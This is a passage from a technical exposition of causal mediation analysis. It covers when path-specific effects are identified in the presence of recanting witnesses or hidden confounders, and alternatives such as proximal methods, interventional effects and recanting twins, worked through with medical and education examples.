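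The independent-noise model assumes that the noise terms of different variables are independent, but a patient's pneumonia with AZT and her pneumonia without it depend on the same noise term. The model allows any relationship between the two, so it doesn't determine how much they overlap. Pneumonia is called a "recanting witness" because along one path it behaves as if the patient took AZT, and along another as if she didn't.

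A crossover trial could in principle reveal the overlap, since researchers would observe whether the same patient gets pneumonia with and without AZT. But this would only work if the first period had no lasting effect and the patient's susceptibility stayed the same, which is hard to believe of AIDS patients with pneumonia.

### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Avin and colleagues prove that a witness rules out identification by constructing two models that give the same results in every experiment but different values for the effect. The graph has the arrows A → L, L → M, L → Y and M → Y. All variables are 0 or 1, with a = 1 and a* = 0. The noise term for L has three equally likely values, and the models differ only in how L responds to treatment.

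| Noise value | All-change model: L(0), L(1) | One-change model: L(0), L(1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Treatment changes L for everyone in the all-change model, but for only a third of people in the one-change model. In both models, M copies L, and Y is 0 only if L, M and a fair coin toss are all 0. The noise terms are independent, so there are no hidden common causes.

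In both models, L is 1 for two thirds of untreated people and one third of treated people. An experiment that sets L replaces the table's values for L, and the rules for M and Y are the same in both models. The two models therefore produce the same results in every experiment and the same observational data.

Now choose only the path A → L → M → Y. Y then receives L(0) directly, while M copies L(1). For Y to be 0, both values of L and the coin must be 0. This never happens in the all-change model, because nobody has L = 0 both with and without treatment. In the one-change model, a third of people do, so the probability is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. (Two tables in the technical report have misprinted labels or numbers, but these results follow from its table of functions.)

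Without treatment, Y is 1 with probability 5/6 in both models. The effect along the path is therefore 1 − 5/6 = 1/6 in the all-change model and 5/6 − 5/6 = 0 in the one-change model. The total effect is 2/3 − 5/6 = −1/6 in both. Someone who knew the result of every experiment would know that treatment lowers Y on average, but not whether it raises Y along this path or has no effect along it.

The result extends to larger graphs. Avin and colleagues apply their rules for moving and dropping blocked arrows until neither rule applies. If the original graph had a witness, some variable in the resulting graph has both a live and a blocked arrow leaving it. They then combine the functions around that variable until only the small graph is left. They also choose the functions for M and Y so that any difference in the joint distribution of L(0) and L(1) produces a difference in Y. Allowing hidden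 common causes doesn't make the effect identifiable, because it only adds more models to rule out.

However, the theorem allows for some data sets that do determine the effect. For example, if experiments showed that nobody gets pneumonia without AZT, there would be no overlap to work out, and survival in the antibiotics question would be 65%.

### Why experiments are enough without a witness

If there is no witness, the same rules can move every block to an arrow that leaves A. Each variable affected by A then needs to respond to only one treatment value. Steen and Vansteelandt give the resulting formula, which works like the g-formula but lets A take different values for different variables:

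$$P(Y^{\rho}(a)=y)=\sum_{\text{other variables}}\ \prod_{V\neq A}P(v\mid a_V,\ \text{other parents of }V).$$

The sum runs over all variables except A and Y. If A has an arrow into V, a_V is a when that arrow is live and a* when it is blocked. Otherwise, a_V is omitted. With no hidden common causes, every factor is a conditional frequency, so observational records are enough to calculate the sum if they include every relevant combination of values. The mediation formula is the special case with one mediator.

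### What this means for two ordered mediators

In the JOBS II graph, the workshops (A) affect mental health (Y) along four paths: directly, through confidence (L), through finding work (M), and through confidence and then finding work. F(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) is the mean outcome when A takes a separate value for each path. The value a₂ determines the confidence that affects mental health directly, and a₄ determines the confidence that affects finding work. *Identification, Estimation, and Inference for Sequential Causally Ordered Mediation Pathways* (Kundu, Chen and Song, 2026) states that under the usual assumptions this mean is identified if and only if a₂ = a₄.

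The table applies this rule to six effects, each measured from a starting point with all indices at a*.

| Effect of the workshops | Indices set to a | Identified? |
|---|---|---|
| Through neither confidence nor work | a₁ | yes |
| Through work but not confidence | a₃ | yes |
| Everything through confidence | a₂ and a₄ | yes |
| Through confidence and then work | a₄ | no |
| Everything through work | a₃ and a₄ | no |
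| Everything not through work | a₁ and a₂ | no |

The last two rows are the natural indirect and direct effects with respect to work, which are the effects that most mediation studies want. The natural direct effect requires the mean

$$E[Y(a,L(a),M(a^*,L(a^*)))]=\sum_{l,l',m}E[Y\mid a,l,m]\,P(m\mid a^*,l')\,P(L(a)=l,\ L(a^*)=l').$$

The first two factors come from records, but the last is the joint distribution that no experiment provides. Measuring confidence perfectly doesn't help. Adjusting for it as if it were a baseline covariate blocks the path A → L → M → Y, which is part of the indirect effect, while ignoring it leaves the relationship between work and mental health confounded. Steen and Vansteelandt note that the covariates available in JOBS II were all measured before randomization, so the workshops can't have changed them, but the researchers warn that an improved sense of self-efficacy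 may well have affected re-employment.

No four-way split identifies all four effects. A split switches the four indices from a* to a one at a time, so in all 24 orders a₂ and a₄ switch at different steps. Between those steps the two indices differ, and F is not identified.

Effects along paths that don't pass through L can also be unidentified. If A → M → Y is switched after one of the two paths through L but before the other, its effect is the difference between two unidentified means. Of the 32 versions of path effects that Daniel and colleagues define, only 8 compare two identified means, four for A → Y and four for A → M → Y. Their estimates for Izhevsk therefore relied on an assumed correlation between a man's two body mass indices.

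Merging the two paths through L solves the problem because a₂ and a₄ then switch together. All six of the resulting three-way splits use only identified means.

Kundu and colleagues extend this approach to any number of ordered mediators. They group paths by the first mediator on them, so K mediators give K + 1 identified parts. Ten mediators can create 1,024 directed paths, but this split has only 11 parts. (Their printed formula for the merged effect with two mediators still contains a mean with both L(a) and L(a*). This appears to be a slip, because their general definition avoids it.)

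Merging loses some detail that researchers may want. In one of Kundu and colleagues' examples, a mother's exposure to lead during pregnancy may affect her child's birth weight (L), then lipids in the child's blood (M) and finally body mass index (Y). The merged effect covers every path that starts with a change in birth weight, so it can't show how much of the effect passes through lipids. That matters to anyone considering treating the lipids.

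### Assuming that L and M do not interact

Stronger assumptions can restore identification without merging. Some make the joint distribution of L(a) and L(a*) irrelevant, while others specify it.

Tchetgen Tchetgen and VanderWeele (2012), in *On Identification of Natural Direct Effects when a Confounder of the Mediator*, show that natural direct effects are identified if L and M have no additive interaction in their effect on the mean outcome. To see why, suppose that E[Y | a, l, m] is the sum of one term that depends on a and l and another that depends on a and m. Write g(a, l) and h(a, m) for these terms. Then

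$$E[Y(a,L(a),M(a^*,L(a^*)))]=\sum_l g(a,l)\,P(l\mid a)+\sum_m h(a,m)\,P(m\mid a^*).$$

L(a) affects only the first sum and L(a*) only the second, so we no longer need to know how they are related. Suppose that with AZT, 80% of patients with neither pneumonia nor antibiotics survive, that pneumonia always lowers survival by 30 percentage points, and that antibiotics always raise it by 10. If 50% of patients have pneumonia and 20% take antibiotics, survival is 80 − 0.5 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 67%, regardless of how many patients have pneumonia and also take antibiotics.

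This assumption allows treatment to interact with L or with M, and L can have any number of values. Data can also contradict it, because it concerns average outcomes under settings that experimenters could create. It is clearly false in the original AZT example, where antibiotics add 40 points to survival among patients with pneumonia and nothing among the others. It will often be false when M is a treatment for the condition L. Whether it holds also depends on the scale, so two factors that each multiply a risk will usually violate it.

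Assuming linearity gives the same result but is more restrictive, because it also rules out interactions with the treatment and curved relationships anywhere along the paths.

### Assuming how L responds to treatment

Robins and Richardson show that identification in this graph requires only rank preservation, not linearity. Suppose L is continuous, such as a confidence score. Rank preservation means that if one job seeker would be more confident than another without the workshops, she would also be more confident with them, so someone at the 30th percentile without the workshops would be at the 30th percentile with them. We can then calculate L(a) from L(a*) by matching percentiles between the two arms of a trial.

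The assumption would fail if the workshops helped shy people so much that they overtook some who had been more confident. A trial wouldn't reveal this, because it shows the distribution of confidence in each arm but not how confident any participant would have been in the other arm.

If L has only two values, assuming a monotone response is enough to identify the effect. This means that treatment never changes L in one of the two directions. Tchetgen Tchetgen and VanderWeele use this assumption for a single binary confounder, and they get a similar result for several binary confounders by also assuming a form of independence. In the AZT example, a monotone response would mean that AZT never prevents pneumonia. All patients who get pneumonia without AZT would then also get it with AZT, and the answer to the antibiotics question would be 73%. In the pair of models that no experiment can tell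 apart, treatment lowers the average of L. Assuming that it never raises L rules out the all-change model and leaves an effect of zero.

The required assumption, that AZT never prevents pneumonia, is a claim about every individual. Average rates can refute it only if pneumonia is less common with AZT. A higher rate with AZT is compatible with the assumption but doesn't prove it, because an antiviral drug might plausibly cause pneumonia in some patients and prevent it in others by strengthening their immune systems.

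A monotone response is not enough for identification if L has three ordered levels. If treatment never lowers L, six combinations of L(a*) and L(a) are possible. The distributions in the two arms impose only five independent conditions on their probabilities, so one parameter remains free. *Mediation analysis in longitudinal intervention studies with an ordinal treatment-dependent confounder* (2026) therefore identifies its effects only up to a sensitivity parameter, which the analyst must vary over plausible values.

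One could also assume that L(a) and L(a*) are independent. In the AZT example, 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of patients would then get pneumonia only with AZT and 10% would get it both with and without, so survival in the antibiotics question would be 0.5 × 90 + 0.1 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 69%. Robins and Richardson describe a model in which this would hold, where L has one set of causes with treatment and an unrelated set without it. A cause that acts in both cases would usually make L(a) and L(a*) dependent. Frailty, for example, presumably makes pneumonia more likely whether or not a patient takes AZT. Adjusting for measured frailty would help only if no other cause acted in both cases.

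The same data give 73% survival if we assume that AZT never prevents pneumonia, and 69% if we assume independence. Robins and Richardson point out that we cannot use data to choose between independence and a deterministic link such as rank preservation, because neither restricts what we can observe. They advise against adopting such assumptions just to make an effect identifiable.

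## What can be identified when some common causes are hidden?

If the graph includes every common cause of its variables, the witness test is enough to determine which effects are identified, but researchers can rarely claim that a graph is this complete. Hidden common causes make more effects unidentifiable, including some without a recanting witness, but other effects can still be identified.

Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, uses an example from HIV treatment. Antiretroviral drugs have side effects, and patients with side effects often skip doses. A patient's general health influences both how badly she reacts to a drug and whether she survives, but nobody measures it because it is hard to define. Shpitser's example covers two months of treatment, but one is enough here. Let A be the choice between a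 new drug (a) and an old one (a*), L side effects, M taking the drug regularly and Y survival. There are arrows from A to L, M and Y, from L to M and Y, and from M to Y. General health is the hidden common cause of L and Y.

### Bidirected edges and districts

We can represent frailty with a double-headed arrow, L ↔ Y, instead of a node. This arrow, called a bidirected edge, means only that some hidden variable affects both L and Y. If a hidden variable affects three observed variables, we draw a bidirected edge between each pair.

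A district is a set of observed variables connected by bidirected edges, directly or in a chain. A variable with no such edge is a district by itself. Two variables can belong to the same district without sharing a cause, as L and Y do in L ↔ M ↔ Y.

The drug graph has three districts, {A}, {M} and {L, Y}, and the observed distribution has one factor for each:

$$P(a,l,m,y)=P(a)\cdot P(m\mid a,l)\cdot\big[P(l\mid a)\,P(y\mid a,l,m)\big].$$

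Each factor is the distribution that the district's variables would have if an experimenter set all the other variables. For example, the bracket equals P(l, y | do(a, m)). Its second part, P(y | a, l, m), has no causal meaning of its own because it describes patients who happen to have side effects l, not patients in whom an experimenter has produced them.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Half the patients are frail. On the old drug, 60% of frail patients and 20% of the others have side effects. Frail patients survive 60% of the time if they take the old drug regularly and 20% if they don't, and the others 90% and 80%. Side effects themselves do nothing to survival. The records for the old drug nevertheless look like this:

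| | Survival if taken irregularly | Survival if taken regularly |
|---|---|---|
| No side effects | 60% | 80% |
| Side effects | 35% | 67.5% |

Patients with side effects do worse because three quarters of them are frail, compared with a third of the patients without side effects.

### One effect that survives and one that doesn't

Suppose the new drug is one pill a day and the old drug is several. Among patients without side effects, 70% take the old drug regularly and 90% take the new one regularly. Among patients with side effects, 40% take the old drug regularly and 60% take the new one regularly. The effect along A → M → Y alone is how many more patients would survive if the old drug were as convenient as the new one. Calculating it requires the mean of Y(a*, L(a*), M(a, L(a*))).

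To compute it, we need the joint probability of three responses: L(a*) = l, M(a, l) = m and Y(a*, l, m) = y. The noise in M is independent of everything that affects L and Y, so the probability splits in two:

$$P(M(a,l)=m)\;\cdot\;P(L(a^*)=l,\;Y(a^*,l,m)=y).$$

Both responses in the second factor are responses to a*, so a single experiment could show them together, and this factor is the bracket from the records with a* in it. Summing gives

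$$E[Y(a^*,L(a^*),M(a,L(a^*)))]=\sum_{l,m}E[Y\mid a^*,l,m]\,P(m\mid a,l)\,P(l\mid a^*).$$

With the convenient version of the old drug, survival would be 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78% among patients without side effects and 0.6 × 67.5 + 0.4 × 35 = 54.5% among those with them. Since 40% of patients on the old drug have side effects, overall survival would be 0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 54.5 = 68.6%. Survival with the existing old drug is 63.6%, so the effect is 5 percentage points.

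Someone who could observe frailty would get the same answer. In the convenient version, 72% of frail patients and 84% of the others would take the drug regularly, so 48.8% of the frail patients and 88.4% of the others would survive, which again averages 68.6%.

Now take the effect along A → Y alone, which is what the new drug's chemistry would do for survival if side effects and convenience stayed as they are with the old drug. There is no recanting witness, because every path that starts with A → Y is chosen and every other path is left out. But the calculation needs

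$$P(L(a^*)=l,\;Y(a,l,m)=y),$$

which combines side effects on the old drug with survival on the new one. Frailty links the two, and no experiment that gives each patient one drug can show how strongly.

In the two smoking populations from earlier, let A be smoking, L high blood pressure and Y a heart attack, and let M be a constant. Every experiment gives the same results in both populations, but the effect along A → Y is 0 in one and 25 percentage points in the other. Both populations fit a graph with L ↔ Y, where L and Y may share a hidden cause, and even the independent-noise model for the full graph allows both. Experiments therefore can't identify the effect along A → Y in this graph.

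The table lists every effect that passes the witness test in the drug graph, apart from the total effect.

| Chosen paths | Value into L | Value into M | Value into Y | Identified with L ↔ Y? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → M → Y | a* | a | a* | yes |
| All except A → M → Y | a | a* | a | yes |
| A → Y | a* | a* | a | no |
| All except A → Y | a | a | a* | no |
| All that start with A → L | a | a* | a* | no |
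| A → Y and A → M → Y | a* | a | a | no |

The two survivors are the ones that send the same value to L and Y.

### Shpitser's complete criterion

To generalize this pattern, Shpitser removes A, keeps only the variables that affect Y by some route that avoids A, and finds the districts among them. A district is "recanting" if a chosen path and an unchosen path both enter it directly from A, even at different variables. If they enter at the same variable, that variable is an ordinary recanting witness, so the older test is a special case.

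If no district is recanting, the distribution of the outcome is

$$P(Y^{\rho}(a)=y)=\sum_{\text{other variables}}\ \prod_{D}P\big(d\mid do(e_D)\big),$$

where D runs over the districts, d is a set of values for the variables in D, and e_D gives the values of their parents outside D. Wherever A is one of those parents, it takes the value a if its arrows into D are live and a* if they are blocked.

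As a procedure, the test has five steps:

1. Replace hidden variables with bidirected edges, drop every variable that affects Y only through A or not at all, and set A aside. List the districts of what remains.
2. Assign a to each arrow out of A whose paths to Y are all chosen, and a* to each arrow whose paths are all left out. If an arrow begins paths of both kinds, stop.
3. Check that no district receives both a and a*. If one does, stop.
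4. Find each district's term, P(d | do(e_D)), from the available data.
5. Multiply the terms and sum over everything except Y.

If step 2 or 3 fails, no experiment on these variables can identify the effect. If step 4 fails, the records are not enough, but an experiment may be. Suppose physicians prefer, for unrecorded reasons, to give the new drug to patients they expect to take it regularly. This adds the edge A ↔ M. There is still no recanting district for the effect along A → M → Y, but the records no longer identify P(m | do(a, l)), because patients on the new drug would have taken any drug unusually regularly. A trial that randomizes the drug would identify this term.

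A hidden common cause of side effects and regular use prevents the effect from being identified, because it joins L, M and Y into one district in which M receives a while L and Y receive a*. Shpitser gives a two-month version of this example, where randomizing the drug doesn't help either.

Step 4 is simpler when there is no recanting district. Shpitser proves that the path-specific effect can then be identified from records exactly when the total effect can. We can therefore write the formula for the total effect with a separate term for each district, and change a to a* in the terms for districts that blocked arrows enter. The terms must be separate because a simplified formula may not allow this change. In the drug graph, for example, E[Y(a)] simplifies to E[Y | a], which has a place for only one treatment value.

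The procedure is sound, meaning that any formula it produces is correct under the assumed model. It is also complete, meaning that if it fails to produce a formula, no other derivation from the same graph and the same kind of data could succeed. This is because at least two models fit the graph and match on all the data but give different values for the effect. For a recanting district, the two models also give the same results in every experiment.

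Completeness concerns what follows from a graph when the functions can take any form. It doesn't guarantee that the graph is right, or that a study has enough patients in each combination of drug, side effects and use. Further assumptions, such as linear equations or a monotone response, may make more effects identifiable. Soundness depends on the independent-noise model for the full graph, including hidden variables. Shpitser warns that none of his identification results hold without that model or at least the cross-world independences it implies.

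### Conditional effects and the potential-outcome calculus

A physician may want the effect for patients of a certain age, or for those who react badly to treatment, instead of an average over everyone. *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson, 2019) shows that the effect within a group defined by a measured variable sometimes can't be computed even when the average effect can.

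An example without side effects shows how. Let C be a fatigue score that physicians use to choose the drug. Depression, which is hidden, raises fatigue and makes patients skip doses. Anemia, also hidden and unrelated to depression, raises fatigue and lowers survival. So the graph has C → A, C ↔ M and C ↔ Y, along with the usual arrows among A, M and Y.

C affects Y only through A, so step 1 drops it. M and Y are then separate districts, and the average is identified. Let Q_a be the distribution of Y and M if every patient received a, which the g-formula computes from the records by averaging over fatigue scores:

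$$Q_a(y,m)=\sum_c P(c)\,P(y,m\mid a,c).$$

Malinsky and colleagues' result for the average can then be written as

$$P(Y(a,M(a^*))=y)=\sum_m\frac{Q_a(y,m)}{Q_a(m)}\,Q_{a^*}(m).$$

The fraction is the probability of y if we set the drug to a and its use to m, and the last factor is the probability of that use under a*.

Among very tired patients, however, those who aren't depressed are more likely to be anemic. So a very tired patient's use of the old drug, which is evidence about depression, is also evidence about anemia and about whether she would survive on the new drug. Conditioning on a given fatigue score brings C back into the graph, where it joins M and Y into one district that receives both values of A.

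Malinsky and colleagues also give a complete algorithm for such questions. It builds on the do-calculus, Pearl's three rules for deriving one experimental quantity from another. Roughly, the rules give conditions for ignoring an observation, treating an observation as an intervention, and ignoring an intervention. The usual notation can't express a nested counterfactual, because do(a) gives A only one value, so Malinsky and colleagues restate the rules for potential outcomes. They also show that a simpler third rule is enough: an intervention on a variable is irrelevant to Y if no causal path leads from that variable to Y once the other interventions are in place.

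They then put a copy of A on each arrow that leaves it, such as A → A_M → M. The copies normally equal A, and an edge intervention becomes an ordinary intervention on them. For the effect along A → M → Y in the drug graph, it sets A_M to a and the copies for L and Y to a*. For a conditional effect, the algorithm has three stages:

- Use the second rule to turn as many of the conditioning variables as possible into interventions.
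- Identify the joint distribution of Y and the conditioning variables that are left, with the district procedure.
- Divide by the distribution of those remaining variables.

If the joint distribution in the second stage is not identified, neither is the conditional effect.

The copies of A can also stand for real components of a treatment that could be assigned separately, such as a drug's chemistry and its packaging. The effect can then be defined by a possible trial, without nested counterfactuals. Under the independent-noise model, this approach and the counterfactual one stay closely linked unless there is a recanting witness, and this link leads to a simpler complete algorithm for path-specific counterfactuals. Treating the copies as components also makes a failed district check easier to interpret. In the drug graph, a trial of a pill with the new chemistry but the old side effects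 and packaging would measure the effect along A → Y directly, but its result can't be predicted from the existing variables.

### Proxies for what nobody measured

The complete algorithm rejects an effect when the graph alone is not enough to identify it, so identifying that effect requires further assumptions. Two papers from 2026 use proximal inference, which adds assumptions about proxies, measured variables that carry information about a hidden one.

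Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, consider the drug graph when side effects (L) are not recorded. L is then a hidden common cause of regular use (M) and survival (Y). This puts M and Y in one district, so even the effect along A → M → Y alone fails the test.

Suppose side effects have two proxies, a blood marker W and a note Z that the patient complained at the clinic. Wu and colleagues assume that the marker is unrelated to the drug, its use and the complaint, given side effects and baseline covariates. They also assume that the complaint is unrelated to use and survival, given side effects, the drug and the covariates. These assumptions allow the drug to influence complaints directly and the marker to influence survival. But the second assumption fails if a nurse who hears a complaint urges the patient to keep taking her pills.

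The proxies must also vary enough with L. This condition is called completeness, but it is unrelated to complete algorithms. It means that no function of L, other than the zero function, averages to zero at every value of the proxy. For categorical variables, each proxy must therefore have at least as many categories as L.

The method looks for bridge functions, which are functions of the marker that have the right average among patients with each level of side effects. Leaving out baseline covariates, the first Wu and colleagues formula uses two of them:

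$$\begin{aligned}
E[Y\mid Z,M,a^*]&=E[h_0(W,M)\mid Z,M,a^*],\\
E[h_0(W,M)\mid Z,a]&=E[h_1(W)\mid Z,a],\\
E[Y(a^*,L(a^*),M(a,L(a^*)))]&=E[h_1(W)\mid a^*].
\end{aligned}$$

The first line gives a stand-in for survival on the old drug. The second averages this stand-in over how patients use the new drug, and the third averages the result over the markers of patients on the old drug.

In our example, the second bridge function, h₁, has to average 78% among patients without side effects and 54.5% among patients with them. If the marker is raised in 25% of the first group and 75% of the second, h₁ must be 89.75% for a normal marker and 42.75% for a raised one. These values are further apart than 78% and 54.5% because the marker misclassifies a quarter of each group. On the old drug, 45% of patients have a raised marker, so the answer is 0.55 × 89.75 + 0.45 × 42.75 = 68.6%, the same as when side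 effects were recorded.

A researcher would know neither the marker's error rates nor the two target percentages, so the method also needs data on complaints. The share of patients with side effects differs between those who complain and those who don't, so the two groups give two equations for the bridge function's two unknown values at each step.

In *Proximal Path-Specific Inference*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider a different case, in which L is measured but a hidden variable affects A, L, M and Y. They estimate the effect along A → M → Y with the other paths held at a, whereas Wu and colleagues hold them at a*. They use two proxies, Z and W, for the hidden variable. Z may influence the treatment but must otherwise be connected to L, M and Y only through shared causes. W may influence the outcome but must not affect the treatment, L or M, or be affected by them. Cross-world independence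 must still hold, but now among people with the same value of the hidden variable and the same covariates.

Bai and colleagues use American birth records to ask whether adequate prenatal care (A) prevents preterm birth (Y) by reducing preeclampsia (M), a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Smoking during pregnancy is L. Earlier analyses had found, oddly, that care raises the risk of preterm birth through preeclampsia. Bai and colleagues suggest this may be because care persuades women to stop smoking, and withdrawal may worsen preeclampsia in the short term. The natural indirect effect includes that route, A → L → M → Y, so it could be harmful overall even if care reduces preeclampsia directly. The effect along A → M → Y excludes it. They worry about hidden confounding by exposure to violence, racism and discrimination, which the records don't contain.

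Both papers combine several identification formulas into one estimator. Bai and colleagues combine four, and their estimator remains consistent if all the models needed for at least one formula are correct. They tested it in two simulation studies, one semiparametric and one nonparametric, and conclude from these and the birth records that the method gives robust and interpretable estimates. Wu and colleagues also support their estimator with simulations and an application to real data.

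This robustness protects against errors in the statistical models but not against a bad choice of proxy. In the birth records, a variable that reflects discrimination and influences prenatal care can serve as Z only if it has no separate effect on smoking. A mother's education, for example, would probably fail this requirement. Simulations can't show whether a proxy meets this requirement, because whoever writes the simulation decides what the proxies affect.

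## Can random draws of the mediator replace natural effects?

If neither the graph nor a credible extra assumption identifies a natural effect, researchers can estimate a different effect. The most popular substitute replaces the value a person's mediator would have taken with one drawn at random from similar people.

Let G(a*) be a random draw from the distribution of M(a*) among people with the same baseline covariates C, and let G(a) be the same for M(a). The interventional direct and indirect effects are

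$$\begin{aligned}
IDE&=E[Y(a,G(a^*))]-E[Y(a^*,G(a^*))],\\
IIE&=E[Y(a,G(a))]-E[Y(a,G(a^*))].
\end{aligned}$$

In *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, Caleb Miles traces the idea to work by Robins in 2003. Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti defined such effects without counterfactuals in 2006, for graphs in which treatment doesn't affect any confounder of M and Y. In 2014, VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins restated them in terms of counterfactuals and allowed for a confounder L that treatment does affect. They called these effects "randomized interventional analogs" of the natural effects.

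### Why the draw needs no cross-world assumption

Within a group of people with the same C,

$$E[Y(a,G(a^*))\mid c]=\sum_m E[Y(a,m)\mid c]\,P(M(a^*)=m\mid c).$$

We needed cross-world independence to reach this line when deriving the mediation formula. Here the line follows from the definition, because a random draw is independent of everything else about the person who receives it. Two experiments would give us both factors, one that sets A and M and another that sets A to a* and records M.

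To compute the effect from records, we still need the other conditions behind the mediation formula, but L can now help C account for the confounding of M and Y. Then

$$E[Y(a,G(a^*))]=\sum_c P(c)\sum_{l,m}E[Y\mid a,l,m,c]\,P(l\mid a,c)\,P(m\mid a^*,c).$$

The formula uses only the distribution of L under a, not the joint distribution of L(a) and L(a*) that made the natural effect unidentifiable. If there is no L, it reduces to the mediation formula, so the 0.32 for the enzyme drug is also its interventional direct effect. This interpretation doesn't require cross-world independence.

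### The overall effect

In the AZT example, 50% of patients have pneumonia (L) with AZT and 20% without it. All patients with pneumonia take antibiotics (M), and no other patients do. Suppose that survival is 10 percentage points higher with AZT than without it for every combination of pneumonia and antibiotics. The table compares patients who take their own antibiotics with patients who receive them by lottery. It relies on experiments that assign antibiotics, because the records contain no patients who had pneumonia and didn't take antibiotics.

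| Treatment | Antibiotics | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| AZT | the patient's own | 85% |
| AZT | drawn at the rate with AZT, 50% | 75% |
| AZT | drawn at the rate without AZT, 20% | 69% |
| No AZT | the patient's own | 78% |
| No AZT | drawn at the rate without AZT, 20% | 71.6% |

The interventional indirect effect is 75 − 69 = 6 points and the direct effect is 69 − 71.6 = −2.6. They add up to 3.4 points, which researchers call the overall effect, but the total effect of AZT is 85 − 78 = 7 points. The overall and total effects differ because the lottery assigns antibiotics without regard to who has pneumonia, so some patients who don't need them get them and others who do need them go without. Drawing only among patients with the same pneumonia status would avoid this, but AZT affects pneumonia, so pneumonia can't be one of the baseline covariates.

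*Types of path-specific causal mediation effects* notes that with random draws of the mediator, the overall effect is still an effect of treatment, but the method no longer decomposes the average treatment effect.

### An indirect effect that nobody has

Miles raises a more serious objection. Suppose half the students in an exam program do extra homework if and only if they are in the program, but homework makes no difference to whether they pass. The other half never do extra homework, but would pass if and only if they did it. The program changes nobody's result through homework, because it changes homework only for students whose results don't depend on it.

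We now draw each student's homework at random from the whole population. Half the students do extra homework with the program and none do without it, so G(a) is 1 half the time and G(a*) is always 0. In the second half of the population, a student who draws extra homework passes. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, although no student has an indirect effect.

Miles proposes that an indirect effect should meet these criteria:

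- **Sharp null.** It is zero if Y(a′, M(a)) = Y(a′, M(a*)) for every person, whether a′ is a or a*.
- **Sharper null.** It is zero if, for every person, either treatment doesn't change M or M doesn't change Y. This version avoids nested counterfactuals, and any effect that meets the sharp criterion also meets this one.
- **Monotonicity.** It doesn't have the wrong sign when every individual effect through M is zero or has the same sign.

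The natural indirect effect meets all of these criteria. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect* (2025) adds that it meets the null criterion whether or not it is identified. This supports the definition but doesn't help anyone estimate the effect.

One could object that the student example relies on a hidden confounder. The draws are supposed to be among similar people, so if the school recorded each student's type before the program, the type would belong in C, and drawing within types would correctly give zero. If the school didn't record it, the type would be a hidden common cause of homework and results, and nobody could compute the interventional effect from the records.

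Miles's counterexample avoids both replies by making the type the noise term of L. In the student example, let L be a mid-term quiz that the first type passes only in the program and the second type passes only outside it. Program status and quiz result together reveal a student's type, so L accounts for all the confounding and the independent-noise model holds. But the program affects the quiz result, so L can't be part of C. Suppose also that 2% of students, whether or not they are in the program, do the opposite of what they usually do about homework by chance. Then every combination occurs in the records, and the identifying formula gives an indirect effect of 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.02) = 0.24, even though no student has one. Miles shows that such a false effect can come arbitrarily close to 1/4 or −1/4 in this kind of example.

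Drawing the mediator from people with the same L as well as C doesn't solve the problem. Miles shows that one version still fails the criteria, and another equals the natural effect, so it is also unidentified.

The criteria can also fail without L if cross-world independence does not hold. In the smoking example, the natural direct effect is zero for every person, but the mediation formula gives 25 percentage points, which is the interventional direct effect. Random draws of the mediator would give high blood pressure to some people who would never have had it as nonsmokers.

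### Replies to the objection

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen anticipated such examples in 2017. They argued that a nonzero interventional effect without any natural indirect effect would be extremely unusual, because the people whose mediator responds to treatment would have to be entirely different from those whose outcome responds to the mediator. Miles replies that ruling this out requires a further assumption, and that even under that assumption the interventional effect can have the wrong sign.

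Suppose a third type of student, making up 10% of the total, does extra homework only in the program and fails because of it, while the other two types make up 45% each. The natural indirect effect is −10 points, and homework helps none of the students whose homework the program changes. But G(a) is now 1 for 55% of students, so the interventional effect is 0.45 × 0.55 − 0.10 × 0.55, or about +19 points.

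The substitute meets all the criteria under stronger assumptions, for example if L and M have no additive interaction in their effect on the mean outcome. But that assumption also identifies the natural effect, so there is little reason to use the substitute instead.

Another defense is that the interventional effect measures what a policy would do. In the original example, a school would raise its pass rate by 25 points if it could assign extra homework by lottery to half its students instead of to none. That number is correct and useful, though it doesn't explain how the program works. Miles accepts this interpretation and finds it especially suitable for research on disparities between groups, where researchers may ask how much a disadvantaged group's outcomes would improve if its members' mediator values were drawn from an advantaged group's distribution. Miles's criteria don't apply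 if the "treatment" is something like race, which many researchers don't consider manipulable.

The defense depends on whether anyone would carry out the policy. Nabi and Benkeser doubt that doctors would often use such random regimes. In the AZT example they are surely right, since no physician would give out antibiotics without considering who has pneumonia.

Miles discusses an analysis of two drug regimens among HIV patients in Nigeria, which estimated an indirect effect through adherence of 0.14 percentage points on the risk of virologic failure. The estimate was not statistically significant, but even if the true interventional effect were known to be 0.14 percentage points, it wouldn't be evidence that the regimen affected any patient's risk through adherence.

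### Recanting twins

Miles left open whether any useful measure could meet the criteria when treatment affects a confounder. In *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022), Díaz offers such a measure for individual paths by drawing the recanting witness, instead of the mediator, at random.

Let T(a) be a random draw from the distribution of L(a) among people with the same C. This draw is called a recanting twin, and it replaces the witness on one of its two routes to Y. The twin effects along the two paths through L are

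$$\begin{aligned}
A\to L\to Y:\quad &E[Y(a^*,L(a),M(a,T(a)))]-E[Y(a^*,L(a^*),M(a,T(a)))],\\
A\to L\to M\to Y:\quad &E[Y(a^*,T(a^*),M(a,L(a)))]-E[Y(a^*,T(a^*),M(a,L(a^*)))].
\end{aligned}$$

In the first line, M responds to the same draw in both terms, so only the value of L that directly enters Y changes. In the second line, the draw enters Y directly in both terms, so only the value of L that enters M changes. No term contains both L(a) and L(a*), so all of them are identified under the independent-noise model. The effects along A → Y and A → M → Y are natural effects, taken in an order that keeps them identified.

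These four effects don't add up to the total effect. The remainder equals the merged effect of all paths through L minus the two twin effects. It is zero if L does not confound M and Y or if treatment does not affect L.

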